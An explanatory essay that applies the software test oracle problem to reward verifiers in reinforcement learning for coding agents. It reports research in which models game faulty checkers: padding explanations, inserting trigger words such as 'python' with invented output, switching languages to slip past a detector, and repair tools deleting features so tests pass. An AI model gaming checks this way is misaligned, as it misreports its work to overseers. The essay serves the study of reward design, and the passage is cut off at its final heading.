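# What the software test oracle problem can teach about specifying rewards for AI

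## Test oracles and reward signals

A test oracle is a procedure that tells a software tester whether a program's observed behaviour is acceptable. Every test needs one, and judging the output is often harder than choosing an input and running the program. An accountant can check a payroll program by working out a few payslips by hand, but nobody has the right answers to check a program that simulates the airflow over a new wing. Software engineers call this difficulty the test oracle problem, and since the 1970s they have studied what to use when no complete oracle exists.

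Reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems by trial and reward, has the same problem. An AI agent attempts a task, a procedure decides whether the attempt earns reward, and training makes rewarded kinds of attempts more likely. That procedure acts as a test oracle. *CodeMidas* (2026), which presents a method for training coding agents on test results, states explicitly that reliable rewards from running code depend on the oracle. The testers' remedies may not carry over unchanged, because a program under test stays the same until a developer reads the verdict and edits the code, while an agent in training changes in whatever direction the verdicts reward, possibly without a developer checking whether those verdicts make sense.

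### The oracle problem

The term "test oracle" seems to come from the computer scientist William Howden, who used it in 1978 in "Introduction to the Theory of Testing". Howden traced it to that work in a 2008 paper, and the standard survey of the field agrees. In 1981 he described the oracle as an external mechanism for checking output. Michael Bolton, writing on the testing blog DevelopSense, quotes Howden's examples, which are tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results, and informal descriptions of design and requirements.

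Elaine Weyuker took up the awkward case in 1982. Some programs are ones that people write "in order to determine the answer in the first place", in the wording that Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, credit to her. If anyone knew the answer, nobody would need the program. Weyuker called such programs non-testable, and Patel and Hierons (2018), in *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems*, treat that phrase and "oracle problem" as interchangeable. (How to test reinforcement-learning software itself, for instance whether a training library computes its updates correctly, is a separate question.)

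"Non-testable" is too strong a term, as Weyuker knew, because a tester can often see that a result is wrong without knowing the right one. Bolton gives the example of the cosine function, which always stays between −1 and 1, so a program that returns 4.2 for cos(72) has a bug whatever the true value is. Bolton argues that an oracle can only help people recognise a problem and can never show that a program is right. This limit is a bigger problem for training than for a developer, because training also needs a reward value for the attempts in which the oracle found no problem.

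### Soundness and completeness

Barr and colleagues give definitions that make the two possible mistakes precise. They start from test activities, which are either stimuli (such as an input, a configuration setting or the contents of a database) or observations (such as an output, running time or power use). A test runs through a sequence *a* of these activities. An oracle *D* is a partial function from such sequences to true or false, where true means acceptable. Because the function is partial, *D* may have no value for some sequences. They also define a probabilistic oracle, which returns a number between 0 and 1.

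Next to *D* stands the ground truth *G*, an imaginary oracle that has a value for every sequence and is always right. Outside trivial cases nobody has access to *G*. It serves as the standard of comparison in two definitions:

- *D* is sound if *D(a)* implies *G(a)*.
- *D* is complete if *G(a)* implies *D(a)*.

A sound oracle accepts only acceptable behaviour, and a complete oracle accepts all acceptable behaviour. Barr and colleagues note that oracles cannot in general be both. An oracle's errors can be measured by its false accept rate α, the share of wrong work that it passes, and its false reject rate β, the share of correct work that it fails.

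Testers and reward researchers use conflicting terms for these errors. In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Cem Kaner calls a false accept a "miss" and a false reject a "false alarm". Papers on rewards call a false accept a "false positive", but testers often use that term for a false reject. The terms "false accept" and "false reject" avoid this confusion.

Cases where an oracle returns "unknown" need more care than the definitions suggest. Howden's 2008 paper classifies incomplete oracles by the results they can return. A necessity oracle returns "invalid" or "unknown". For a program that merges two sorted files, it could return "invalid" if the output's length differs from the combined length of the inputs, and "unknown" if the lengths match. A sufficiency oracle returns "valid" or "unknown". For the same program, it could return "valid" if one file is empty and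 the output equals the other, and "unknown" for most other inputs.

"Unknown" is a useful answer for a tester because it marks the cases that somebody should look at. A pass-or-fail reward cannot express it, so the designer must either leave those attempts out of training or count them as passes or fails. If "unknown" counts as a pass, a necessity oracle becomes a verifier that never fails correct work but may pass a lot of wrong work. A sufficiency oracle that treats "unknown" as a fail never passes wrong work, though it may fail a lot of correct work.

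### An agent sorts invoices

A small task shows both errors. A client asks an agent to write a function that takes a list of invoices and returns them sorted by due date. The client doesn't say how to order invoices due on the same day. The test input is three invoices in the order A, B, C, where A is due on 3 March and B and C are due on 1 March. One verifier checks that the dates in the output are in order. Another compares the output with a single stored answer, B, C, A.

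| Output of the agent's function | Acceptable? | "The dates are in order" | Same as the stored answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, A | yes | accepts | accepts |
| C, B, A | yes | accepts | rejects |
| A, B, C | no | rejects | rejects |
| B, A | no | accepts | rejects |
| empty list | no | accepts | rejects |

The date check compares each pair of neighbouring dates in the output and fails the output if the later date comes first. An empty list has no pairs to compare, so a function whose whole body is `return []` passes on every input. The check is complete but badly unsound. It tests a necessary condition for correctness, and when an output meets that condition, it reports a pass where it should report "unknown".

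Comparison with the stored answer has the opposite fault. On this input it never accepts a wrong list, but it rejects C, B, A, which is just as good. Ten invoices due on the same day have 3,628,800 valid orders, and the stored answer matches only one of them. How often this rejects correct work depends on how agents write the function. Python's built-in sort leaves ties in their original order, so many correct attempts would match a stored answer produced by the same routine. But an agent that reasonably puts the larger of two tied invoices first would fail.

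Here we can repair the check by requiring both that the dates are in order and that the output contains exactly the invoices in the input. Its verdicts are then right in all five rows. This still assumes that any order is acceptable for invoices with the same date, because the client didn't specify one. If the client's bookkeeper expects those invoices in order of invoice number, *G* is different from what the table assumes, and no amount of care with the check would reveal the difference.

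### Where a verdict can come from

Barr and colleagues collected 694 works on test oracles published between 1978 and 2012 and sorted them into four groups by the source of the oracle's verdict.

The largest group, with 317 publications, concerns specified oracles, which judge behaviour against a formal description of what the program should do. The description may be a set of logical conditions, a model of the system's states, or assertions inside the code. The repaired invoice check would be an example. Researchers now also use specified oracles as rewards. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), from a team at UC Berkeley and AWS AI Labs, trains a model against a program verifier, software that tries to prove that a function meets its specification for every input. The team uses a verifier because a model's code can pass tests and still be wrong on inputs the tests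 leave out. However, this method requires someone to write a specification, and most programs don't have one.

Derived oracles (245 publications) are based on other available information. A tester could shuffle the invoices and check that the function returns the same sequence of dates, which is a metamorphic relation. Comparing the function with a second, independently written one is differential testing, and comparing it with last year's version gives a regression oracle. Testers can also use documentation, though it is often vague.

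Implicit oracles (76 publications) rely on general knowledge of what is nearly always wrong, such as crashes, memory leaks and programs that wait on each other forever. They require no knowledge of invoices and apply to almost any program. But they catch little, since a wrong program that just runs `return []` never crashes and so passes. Barr and colleagues also point out an exception, which is that a crash can be acceptable or even desirable in a system whose purpose is to find crashes.

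The remaining 56 publications cover cases with no automated oracle, where a person has to judge the output. Researchers try to reduce that person's work by using fewer tests, shorter tests, or inputs that look like real data. Barr and colleagues mention, as a philosophical aside, that one could regard human judges as sound and complete by definition, which would make correctness a subjective assessment.

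### From verdict to reward

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, each of its attempts at a task is a rollout, and the number an attempt earns is the reward. The verifier is the program, person or other model whose judgment the reward is based on.

For some years, language models' answers were usually judged through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained with those predictions as its reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a training recipe for open language models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a simpler method that replaces the reward model with a deterministic function. The function gives a fixed reward if an answer is verifiably correct and nothing otherwise. *Tulu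 3* used RLVR for mathematics problems and for instructions where a program can check whether the answer complies.

In *ReSyn* (2026), each training example pairs a question *Q* with its own verifier *V*. The policy produces several answers *a*₁, …, *a*_G to the question, and each answer earns a reward *r*_i = *V*(*a*_i), which is 1 or 0. An update then makes the answers that scored 1 more likely and the others less likely. In Barr and colleagues' terms, *V* is an oracle, but one that must give a verdict on every answer rather than leave some undecided.

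"Verifiable" means that a program can compute the verdict, but the verdict may still be wrong. The term "ground truth" can also mislead. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), a paper on mathematical reasoning, follows common usage in describing its data as questions with "ground-truth answers", but these are stored answers, which belong to *D*. The distinction between stored and correct answers hardly matters when a problem has one numerical solution and the data set records it correctly, but it does matter for the invoices.

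Most RLVR systems turn rewards into updates by an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025). It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Any method of this family needs a baseline, a notion of how well the policy could have been expected to do, so that it can tell a good attempt from an average one. The older algorithm PPO trains a second network for this purpose, typically about as large as the policy itself. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of *G* attempts at the same task and uses their average reward as the baseline. The score of attempt *i*, its advantage, is

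A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token (word or word fragment) in the attempt receives this same advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. Two brakes keep it from moving too far: a limit on how much credit any one token can earn for a changed probability, and a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

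Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at the invoice function and two pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If a fraction *p* of the group passes, the advantage is √((1−p)/p) for a pass and −√(p/(1−p)) for a fail, so rarer passes are reinforced more strongly. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 attempts per question. In a group of that size with pass-or-fail rewards, a lone success would have an advantage of about 7.9, whether it was correct or the check had missed an error.

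If all attempts at a task pass, or all fail, every reward equals the group's average and the policy learns nothing from them. *CodeMidas* therefore keeps only tasks on which some attempts succeed and others fail. Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that people often run GRPO with far more attempts per task than other methods use because GRPO scores each attempt against the others.

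The volume of verdicts settles one practical matter. *DeepSeekMath* trained on around 144,000 questions. At 64 attempts each, a single pass through them calls for some nine million verdicts, far more than people could give by hand. (The verdicts in that work came from a learned reward model. Later systems kept the algorithm and put a programmatic check in its place.)

### Past code changes as verifiers

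The most common way to get many verifiers for coding agents is to take them from the history of existing software. This approach comes from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark built from GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. Users file issues to report bugs or request features, and developers respond with pull requests, which propose changes to the code. A good pull request often includes new tests with the fix.

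Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed at least one test file. In each pull request, edits to files with words such as "test" or "testing" in their path became the tests, and all other edits became the reference solution. For each candidate, they restored the project to its state before the change, added the new tests and ran them, then added the solution and ran them again. They kept only candidates for which at least one test failed in the first run and passed in the second, which left 2,294 tasks.

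An agent gets the issue text and the old code, without the new tests. The task counts as solved only if every "fail-to-pass" test now passes and every "pass-to-pass" test, which already passed before the fix, still does. A missing test counts as failed. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so there is usually much less evidence that the agent fixed the bug than that it broke nothing else.

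The two sets of tests are different kinds of oracle. The pass-to-pass tests are derived, because they take the old program's behaviour as the standard. The fail-to-pass tests are assertions that a developer wrote with one particular solution in mind. Running the tests on the old code and then on the developer's fix shows that the verifier rejects one wrong program and accepts one right program, but not whether it would correctly judge any other program an agent might write.

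To avoid some false rejections, Jimenez and colleagues removed tasks whose first run failed because a name didn't exist, since a solver could hardly guess what the original developer had called a new function. For a later edition, SWE-bench Verified, software engineers also manually removed vague issues and overly restrictive tests (*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, 2026). Other benchmarks have since extended the design to more programming languages, issues that include images, and longer tasks; the survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists the main ones.

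SWE-bench measures finished models, but turning the same construction into a reward takes little more than automation. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, which builds Alibaba's language models, describes a pipeline that splits each pull request into a fix patch and a test patch, then packs the old code into a self-contained environment with a script whose pass or fail result is the reward. The script must fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code, and when it doesn't, an AI agent repairs it. Other developers also have models write the tests, as in *CodeMidas*. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) warns that when a model supplies the judgement a test needs, that judgement can be wrong.

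Tests by human developers have the same weakness when they are used apart from the code change they were written for. The Qwen Team concedes that its two runs do not guarantee that the tests match the written task. It found tests of functions unrelated to the task description, and tests whose expected output included a spelling mistake from the original code, so an agent that spelled the word correctly would fail.

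## Work wrongly accepted and work wrongly rejected

If a test wrongly passes buggy code, a developer may miss the bug, but a policy in training also learns to write more code like it. How much a false accept or a false reject harms the policy depends largely on whether the verifier repeats the mistake.

### Errors redrawn on every attempt

Suppose that a verifier's mistakes are pure chance, drawn afresh for every attempt, with a false accept rate α and a false reject rate β. Correct work then earns an average reward of 1 − β and wrong work an average of α, so the gap between them is

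J = (1 − β) − α = 1 − α − β.

A verifier that passes 30% of wrong work and fails 20% of correct work gives wrong work an average reward of 0.3 and correct work an average of 0.8. The difference, 0.5, is known in statistics as Youden's index, or J. Only this difference matters in GRPO, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from the reward for each attempt. While J is positive, correct attempts have a positive advantage on average and wrong attempts a negative one, and the mistaken verdicts cancel out over many attempts. When J is zero, as with a verifier that passes 70% of both correct and wrong work, the reward carries no information about correctness. When J is negative, wrong work gets a higher average reward than correct work.

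Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this gap does over a whole training run. They treat each answer as a choice among a few types of solution and write *p* for the probability that the policy picks a wrong one. In the simplest case, with one right and one wrong type, *p* changes under GRPO at the rate

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Apart from J, nothing in the formula can change the sign, so J alone decides whether wrong answers become rarer or more common. Any positive J eventually drives *p* to zero. Noise affects the rate of learning but not its "fate", and at J = 0.5 training takes roughly twice as many steps. (If *p* is exactly 1, nothing happens, because a policy that is never right gives training nothing to reinforce.) Rad and colleagues checked the prediction by adding random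 errors to test verdicts while a model with 3 billion parameters learned to write Python. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much noise a model tolerates. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems), a set of short programming tasks with three tests each. For each group of 16 attempts at a task, they inverted all the test results with a set probability, drawing again each time the task came up. Without noise, the model averaged 0.890 on 90 held-out problems late in training. Inverting up to 20% of groups lowered the score by less than one point, and inverting 30% lowered it by about two. At 40% the best score fell by about 8 points, and at 50%, where J is zero, it fell by about 30. Later papers usually cite the work as showing little loss up to 15%. The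 tolerance is less certain than the averages suggest, because they had only three to six runs per setting. At 20% noise, their interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Inverting a whole group multiplies every advantage in it by −1. If this happens with probability *q*, the average advantage is (1 − 2*q*) times the correct one, which explains why the model tolerates this noise so well. The factor 1 − 2*q* is J again. Noise in single attempts also changes the ranking within a group, and seems to do more harm. Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 0.864 with 10% noise in single attempts, against 0.891 with 10% noise in whole groups, though the lower figure is based on two runs.

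The theory leaves some results unexplained. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes experiments by Lv and colleagues on inverted rewards. Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards were inverted for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% when none were. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% inverted, even though J is still 0.4 at that rate. Gupta and Joshi also point out that "rate, not fate" assumes no penalty for drifting from the reference model. With such a penalty, Rad and colleagues' equations settle at a mix of right and wrong answers that depends on J, and longer training doesn't remove the wrong ones.

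### Errors that repeat

A test suite returns the same result every time it runs on the same program. The check that invoice dates are in order always passes `return []`, so the probability of accepting that program is 1, whatever α is across all wrong programs. The program receives the same reward as a perfect function, and further attempts will not average the error away.

Suppose 25% of a policy's attempts at a task are correct, 37.5% are wrong but always pass, and 37.5% are wrong and always fail. Passing earns 1 and failing earns 0, so the average reward equals the pass rate, 62.5%. Each update multiplies a share by 1 plus its reward minus the average. In the first update, both passing shares grow by a factor of 1.375, and the failing share shrinks to 0.375 of its size. The last column shows the result if the verifier instead passed half of all wrong work at random.

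| Updates | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Wrong and rejected | Pass rate | Correct, if errors were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 62.5% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 34.4% | 51.6% | 14.1% | 85.9% | 34.4% |
| 2 | 39.2% | 58.8% | 2.0% | 98.0% | 45.7% |
| 3 | 40.0% | 60.0% | 0.04% | 99.96% | 58.1% |

The pass rate climbs towards 100%, while the share of correct programs levels off at 40%. The shares of correct programs and accepted wrong ones always grow by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 2 to 3. In general, if a fraction *c* of attempts is correct at the start and a fraction *w* is wrong but accepted, the correct share levels off at *c*/(*c* + *w*).

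With random errors, correctness would keep rising towards 100%, even though both verifiers start with the same error rates. Each passes half of the wrong work and fails no correct work, so J is 0.5. The random verifier continues to fail half of the wrong work, but the persistent one soon receives hardly any that it can fail. On the policy's current output, the persistent verifier's α rises from 50% to nearly 100% and its J falls from 0.5 to nearly zero. The gap formula still holds at every step, but a J measured before training soon goes out of date.

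This example assumes that verdicts never change, that the verifier never rejects correct programs, that chance in sampling has no effect, and that the policy produces no new kinds of program. A smaller update would only take longer to reach the same 40%. The update rule is also a choice, and it matches the equation that Rad and colleagues derive for training in which a penalty limits how far each update moves the policy. Without the penalty, their equation favours whichever correct solution was most common at the start. Because updates depend only on reward, the same should hold for wrong solutions that pass. If the wrong 37.5% were all one program and the correct 25% another, the wrong program would eventually take over completely, but if the 37.5% were split equally among ten programs, the correct one would.

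Persistent false rejects are usually less harmful than false accepts. If a stored answer rules out functions that put the larger of two tied invoices first, the policy soon stops writing them and uses Python's built-in sort, which is also correct. Such errors still do some harm, because the policy has to find a form of correct work that the verifier accepts. Gupta and Joshi report that Xu and colleagues examined 226,000 mathematics answers that a rule-based checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct, most often with an unexpected language, format or notation. A model trained with these errors repaired had a final score of 54.5, compared with 51.8 without the repair. If a verifier rejects every answer in some field, training can't improve the policy in that field.

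### Faults planted in an arithmetic checker

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can check every answer exactly, and planted faults in the checker. The table gives the percentage of new sums that each of two models got right on a single attempt after training.

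| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| passes 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| fails 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| fails correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| passes answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| passes anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| passes anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

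For random errors, it isn't clear which kind does more harm. False rejects harmed OLMo3-7B more, while Gupta and Joshi note that false accepts did more damage in Rad and colleagues' experiments at the same J. For systematic errors, the difference is large. Both models learned to avoid the formula marker. Even when the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen eventually improved by answering in Chinese, and OLMo got past the language detector by inserting repetitive English words.

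The two trigger words led to different results. With "Certainly", the models put the word at the start and then mostly did the sum properly. Once nearly every attempt contained the word, nearly all of them passed, which left the policy little to learn from. With "python", the models wrote something that looked like Python code, followed by an invented output. The share example can't produce a collapse like this because it treats each program separately, whereas language models learn habits that affect many answers at once. About a fifth of answers were right at the start of training, so an answer without the trigger earned a reward about one time in five. An answer containing "python" always earned one, so the habit spread even though it made the arithmetic worse.

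Egashira and colleagues measured this with a trigger's "conditional advantage", which is the average advantage of all attempts that contain the trigger, computed from the correct rewards. A positive value means that attempts with the trigger tend to be better than average. They then did 51 training runs, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau, often even when they were rare at first. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause a collapse, while rare ones tended to disappear and leave training almost unharmed.

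An overall error rate doesn't capture any of this. A checker that accepted answers slightly too high but not slightly too low passed fewer wrong answers at the start than one that tolerated small errors in both directions, yet the outcome was worse. The word "python" did no damage to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which never wrote it. Using the correct checker on every tenth step was mostly enough to prevent a plateau, but preventing the collapse required using it on every second step.

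### Training on weak tests and on stronger ones

Egashira and colleagues chose their faults, and a real test suite might not have such damaging ones. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, therefore studied the faults that MBPP already has. The original tasks have about three tests each, and an extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 automatically generated ones. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 tasks for 400 steps, changing only whether the original tests or the extra tests served as the reward, and repeated each version with five random seeds. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main comparison before the runs and setting 1.5 points as the loss that would count as important.

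Zhang then tested all models on 128 other MBPP tasks and 164 tasks from HumanEval+, another Python benchmark, using extra tests to score both sets. Models trained on the stronger tests scored 0.20 points higher on average, with an upper bound of 0.75 points at 95% confidence. During training, the models with the original tests had earned 8.37 points more reward. The original tests made progress look better than it was, but they had little measurable effect on what the models could do.

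Before training, Zhang also predicted which tasks would produce false accepts. Zhang took 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and calculated how many of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. Across tasks, this figure had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded attempts in training that failed the extra tests. On the tasks this check flagged, 45.9% of rewarded attempts failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

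Failing an extra test doesn't prove that a program is wrong, because the extra tests contain mistakes too. Zhang classified all 2,821 rewarded attempts that failed extra tests, using written rules for each kind of case, and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong (interval 36.4% to 60.5%). The other failures had causes such as a test rejecting correct code, using an input the task didn't allow, or running out of time. This analysis was exploratory, and the figure was 68.84% before Zhang refined the rules. For two other small models, from the DeepSeek and Llama families, the figures were 45% and 63%, and the correlations with the earlier check were 0.81 and 0.70.

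The models lost little even though about half of these rewards went to wrong code, partly because about two thirds of the tasks showed no false accepts in the check before training. Where false accepts were worst, the model also rarely wrote correct programs that wrong ones could displace. On tasks where every sampled pass was a false accept, only 14.9% of the groups with both passes and fails contained a correct solution. The share of false accepts among rewarded attempts also stayed flat, at around 15%. The share example predicts a constant share too, since accepted wrong programs there make up 60% of all passing work at every step. Zhang found that the untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs, and concludes that training selected existing errors rather than teaching new ones.

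The small average effect may not hold for larger models or longer training. Training added only about 2.3 to 2.9 points on the MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+, so a loss of 0.75 points would be roughly a third of the gain, and a model that learns more from its rewards could lose more. Developers are also likely to give larger models harder tasks, on which correct attempts may be rare. If 1% of attempts are correct and 5% are wrong but accepted, the share example ends with only 17% correct. Larger models can also write things that a 1.5-billion-parameter model never would, and may deliberately look for whatever passes.

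Zhang trained the two other models for longer, 800 steps, and found no increase in false accepts. For the Llama model, however, the test would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time, and the runs used the same 250 tasks. Some failures take longer to appear. Gupta and Joshi describe work by He and colleagues in which models earned reward for agreeing with the majority of their own answers, and even the most stable of these runs collapsed by about 1,000 steps. Little of the research covers large models. The trained models in Gupta and Joshi's survey rarely have more than 32 billion parameters, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

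### An exact oracle made worse on purpose

Zhang had to use a second imperfect test suite as the standard. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task whose correct reward can be computed exactly. A set of access rules allows or blocks an AI agent's actions depending on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. A model has to explain a decision by citing the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of features, so a program can check them all and list every minimal set of features that is enough to determine the decision. The exact reward is high if the model cites features that matter and leaves out the rest.

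Arunkumar and colleagues then made seven verifiers, each with one realistic fault, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each for 150 steps. The exact verifier scored every attempt in the background. Before this training, the model scored 0.731 on new sets of rules, and training on the exact reward raised the score to 0.871 on average.

One faulty verifier checked whether the cited features were enough to fix the decision, but didn't penalise unnecessary ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, such as by citing eight features where three mattered. By the end, its score from the verifier was 0.940, while its true score had fallen to 0.667. This is reward hacking, and a different verifier that checked only for missing features produced it too. With a verifier that checked only whether the decision was right, nearly every attempt passed at once, so the model learned nothing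 from 137 of the 150 steps and ended at 0.714. Random errors in reading the cited features weakened the learning signal but didn't lead to padding. Neither a verifier that confused a few related features nor a language model acting as judge did much harm.

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues gave each verifier pairs of explanations and counted how often it preferred the worse one, counting ties as half. They also recorded whether it scored explanations too high or too low on average. The verifier that checked only for missing features chose wrongly 13% of the time, about as often as one with 15% random reading errors (14%). But it scored explanations too high, and only the model trained with it learned to pad its explanations. These two measurements, together with a short trial of how quickly rewards reached their maximum, predicted which kind of failure would follow.

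They did not predict how bad the harm would be. The verifier that ignored unnecessary features did harm in all ten further runs, which included variations such as a second model and different training software. In seven of them, the harm was clearly larger than chance would explain. The amount of harm varied from run to run, and five preregistered attempts to explain the variation were inconclusive.

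## Searching for whatever passes the tests

When a developer introduces a bug, it usually has nothing to do with the tests, which may catch it or miss it. A process that generates many candidate programs and keeps the ones that pass is different, because the tests determine which mistakes remain. This is selection pressure on an oracle, and it grows with the number of candidates and with how strongly the process favours those that pass. Under enough of it, most of the programs that pass can do so because of a gap in the tests that an ordinary bug would rarely hit.

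Reinforcement learning exerts this pressure by changing the policy, but the effect appears even when nothing learns.

### Drawing until one attempt passes

Suppose a model attempts a task again and again, starting from scratch each time, until the verifier passes an attempt. Each attempt is correct with probability *p*. It is correct and accepted with probability *p*(1 − β), and wrong but accepted with probability (1 − *p*)α. The process throws all other attempts away, so the one it finally returns is correct with probability

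p(1 − β) / (p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α).

With α = 0.1 and β = 0, this is 81% for a model that gets 30% of attempts right, and 9% for a model that gets 1% right. The first model needs about three attempts on average to pass, and the second about nine. The formula doesn't include the number of attempts allowed, so a larger budget makes a pass more likely but doesn't make a passing answer more likely to be correct. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) pointed out earlier, in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, that repeated sampling can't reduce a verifier's chance of passing a wrong answer, so that chance limits accuracy at any computing budget.

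A pass multiplies the odds that an attempt is correct by (1 − β)/α, which is 10 in this example. That helps a lot if the odds start at 3 to 7, but very little if they start at 1 to 99. When *p* is 0.01, the returned attempt is at least 90% likely to be correct only if the verifier passes no more than about one in 900 wrong attempts.

Verifiers with the same Youden's index J, which determines the direction of training when errors are random, can return correct work at different rates. A verifier with α = 0.5 and β = 0 and one with α = 0.1 and β = 0.4 both have a J of 0.5, but at *p* = 0.3 the first returns correct work 46% of the time and the second 72%. If α is zero, false rejections only use up attempts, so Stroebl and colleagues consider them less of a problem for verifiers such as proof checkers. But with an α of 0.1, raising β from 0 to 0.5 also lowers the share of correct results at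 *p* = 0.3 from 81% to 68%.

The formula also gives the 40% at which training levelled off in the earlier example of errors that repeat (*p* = 0.25, α = 0.5, β = 0). Training in that example only changed how often the policy wrote programs it was already writing, so it reached the same percentage that filtering would have.

### Weak models and hard tasks

Stroebl and colleagues measured the ceiling by drawing at least 200 attempts per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. They used the original tests as the verifier, then ran the extended tests on whatever passed. Weaker models had a larger share of false accepts among their passes, and the relation was nearly linear. For some weaker models, even an attempt that passed the original tests was less likely to be correct than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, so no number of attempts would let them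 match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy. In one typical false accept, a function that should return the positive numbers in a list also turned fractions into whole numbers, which the original tests missed because they contained only whole numbers.

The size of these gaps is less certain than their direction. Stroebl and colleagues counted a program as wrong if it failed an extended test, but Zhang later classified such failures on MBPP and confirmed only about half as wrong code. Stroebl and colleagues did remove 28 tasks on which every passing program from every model failed the extended tests, because this suggested that the tests were faulty. They expect the remaining ambiguities to affect weak and strong models alike, but haven't tested this.

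They also found that the share of false accepts rises with the number of attempts. This happens because tasks differ in difficulty, even though the formula for any single task doesn't depend on the number of attempts. Suppose that half of the tasks have a *p* of 0.3 and half have a *p* of 0.01, again with α = 0.1 and β = 0.

| Attempts allowed per task | Tasks with a correct result | Tasks with a wrong result | Correct share of results |
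|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 8.5% | 65% |
| 3 | 31.7% | 20.4% | 61% |
| 10 | 43.3% | 40.5% | 52% |
| no limit | 45.1% | 54.9% | 45% |

Most easy tasks get a passing result within a few attempts. The remaining tasks are mostly hard, and nearly every result that passes on them is wrong. Going beyond ten attempts adds less than two points of correct results and more than 14 points of wrong ones. If a wrong result does as much harm as a correct one does good, a limit of three attempts is best here, and allowing unlimited attempts is worse than making none.

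Real models behave in much the same way. Stroebl and colleagues assumed that a wrong result does four times as much harm as a correct one does good. Under that assumption, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computing was free. False accepts accumulated much faster in some model families than in others, and the researchers found no obvious reason why.

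Developers also train models on the attempts that pass, so wrong programs that pass become examples to imitate. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that this limits how much a weak model can gain from training on its own passing attempts, though they didn't test that.

### Automated program repair

Software engineers ran into this problem long before language models could write code. Automated program repair tools search for a change that removes a bug, and GenProg is one of the best-known early ones. It starts with a faulty program, some tests that the program passes and at least one that it fails because of the bug. It makes variants by deleting, inserting or replacing statements, using code from elsewhere in the same program. Then it runs the tests on each variant and builds new variants from the ones that do best, until one passes every test.

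*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the patches that GenProg and two similar tools had produced. The overwhelming majority were wrong, and each amounted to a single change that deleted functionality. Some removed features that people wanted, and some opened security holes. Most of the patches didn't produce the right output even on the tests' own inputs, and had passed only because of errors in the software that evaluated them. Wrong patches had therefore passed because of faults in the test scripts as well as gaps in the tests.

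Qi and colleagues built a tool called Kali that only removes functionality. It found at least as many correct patches as each of the earlier tools. Deletion works so well because a test that fails when a feature is broken may pass once the feature is gone, as long as no other test depends on that feature. A function that returns an empty list passes the check on invoice dates for the same reason.

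*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) used one set of tests to guide the search for a patch and a separate set to judge the result. It calls a patch overfitted if it passes the first set but breaks behaviour outside it, like a statistical model that fits its data too closely. The repair tools were unlikely to increase the share of independent tests that a program passed. On programs that already passed most tests, the tools were as likely to break something as to fix it. Patches were better when the guiding tests covered more of the program, which suggests that better tests help even when the search selects for passing them.

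Smith and colleagues also studied beginners who fixed the same kind of bugs by hand. The beginners overfitted too, and the tools did no worse. So a developer and a search process differ in degree. A student who edits a program until the tests pass is also searching, but tries far fewer variants and usually has some idea of what the program is for.

### A monitor for shortcuts

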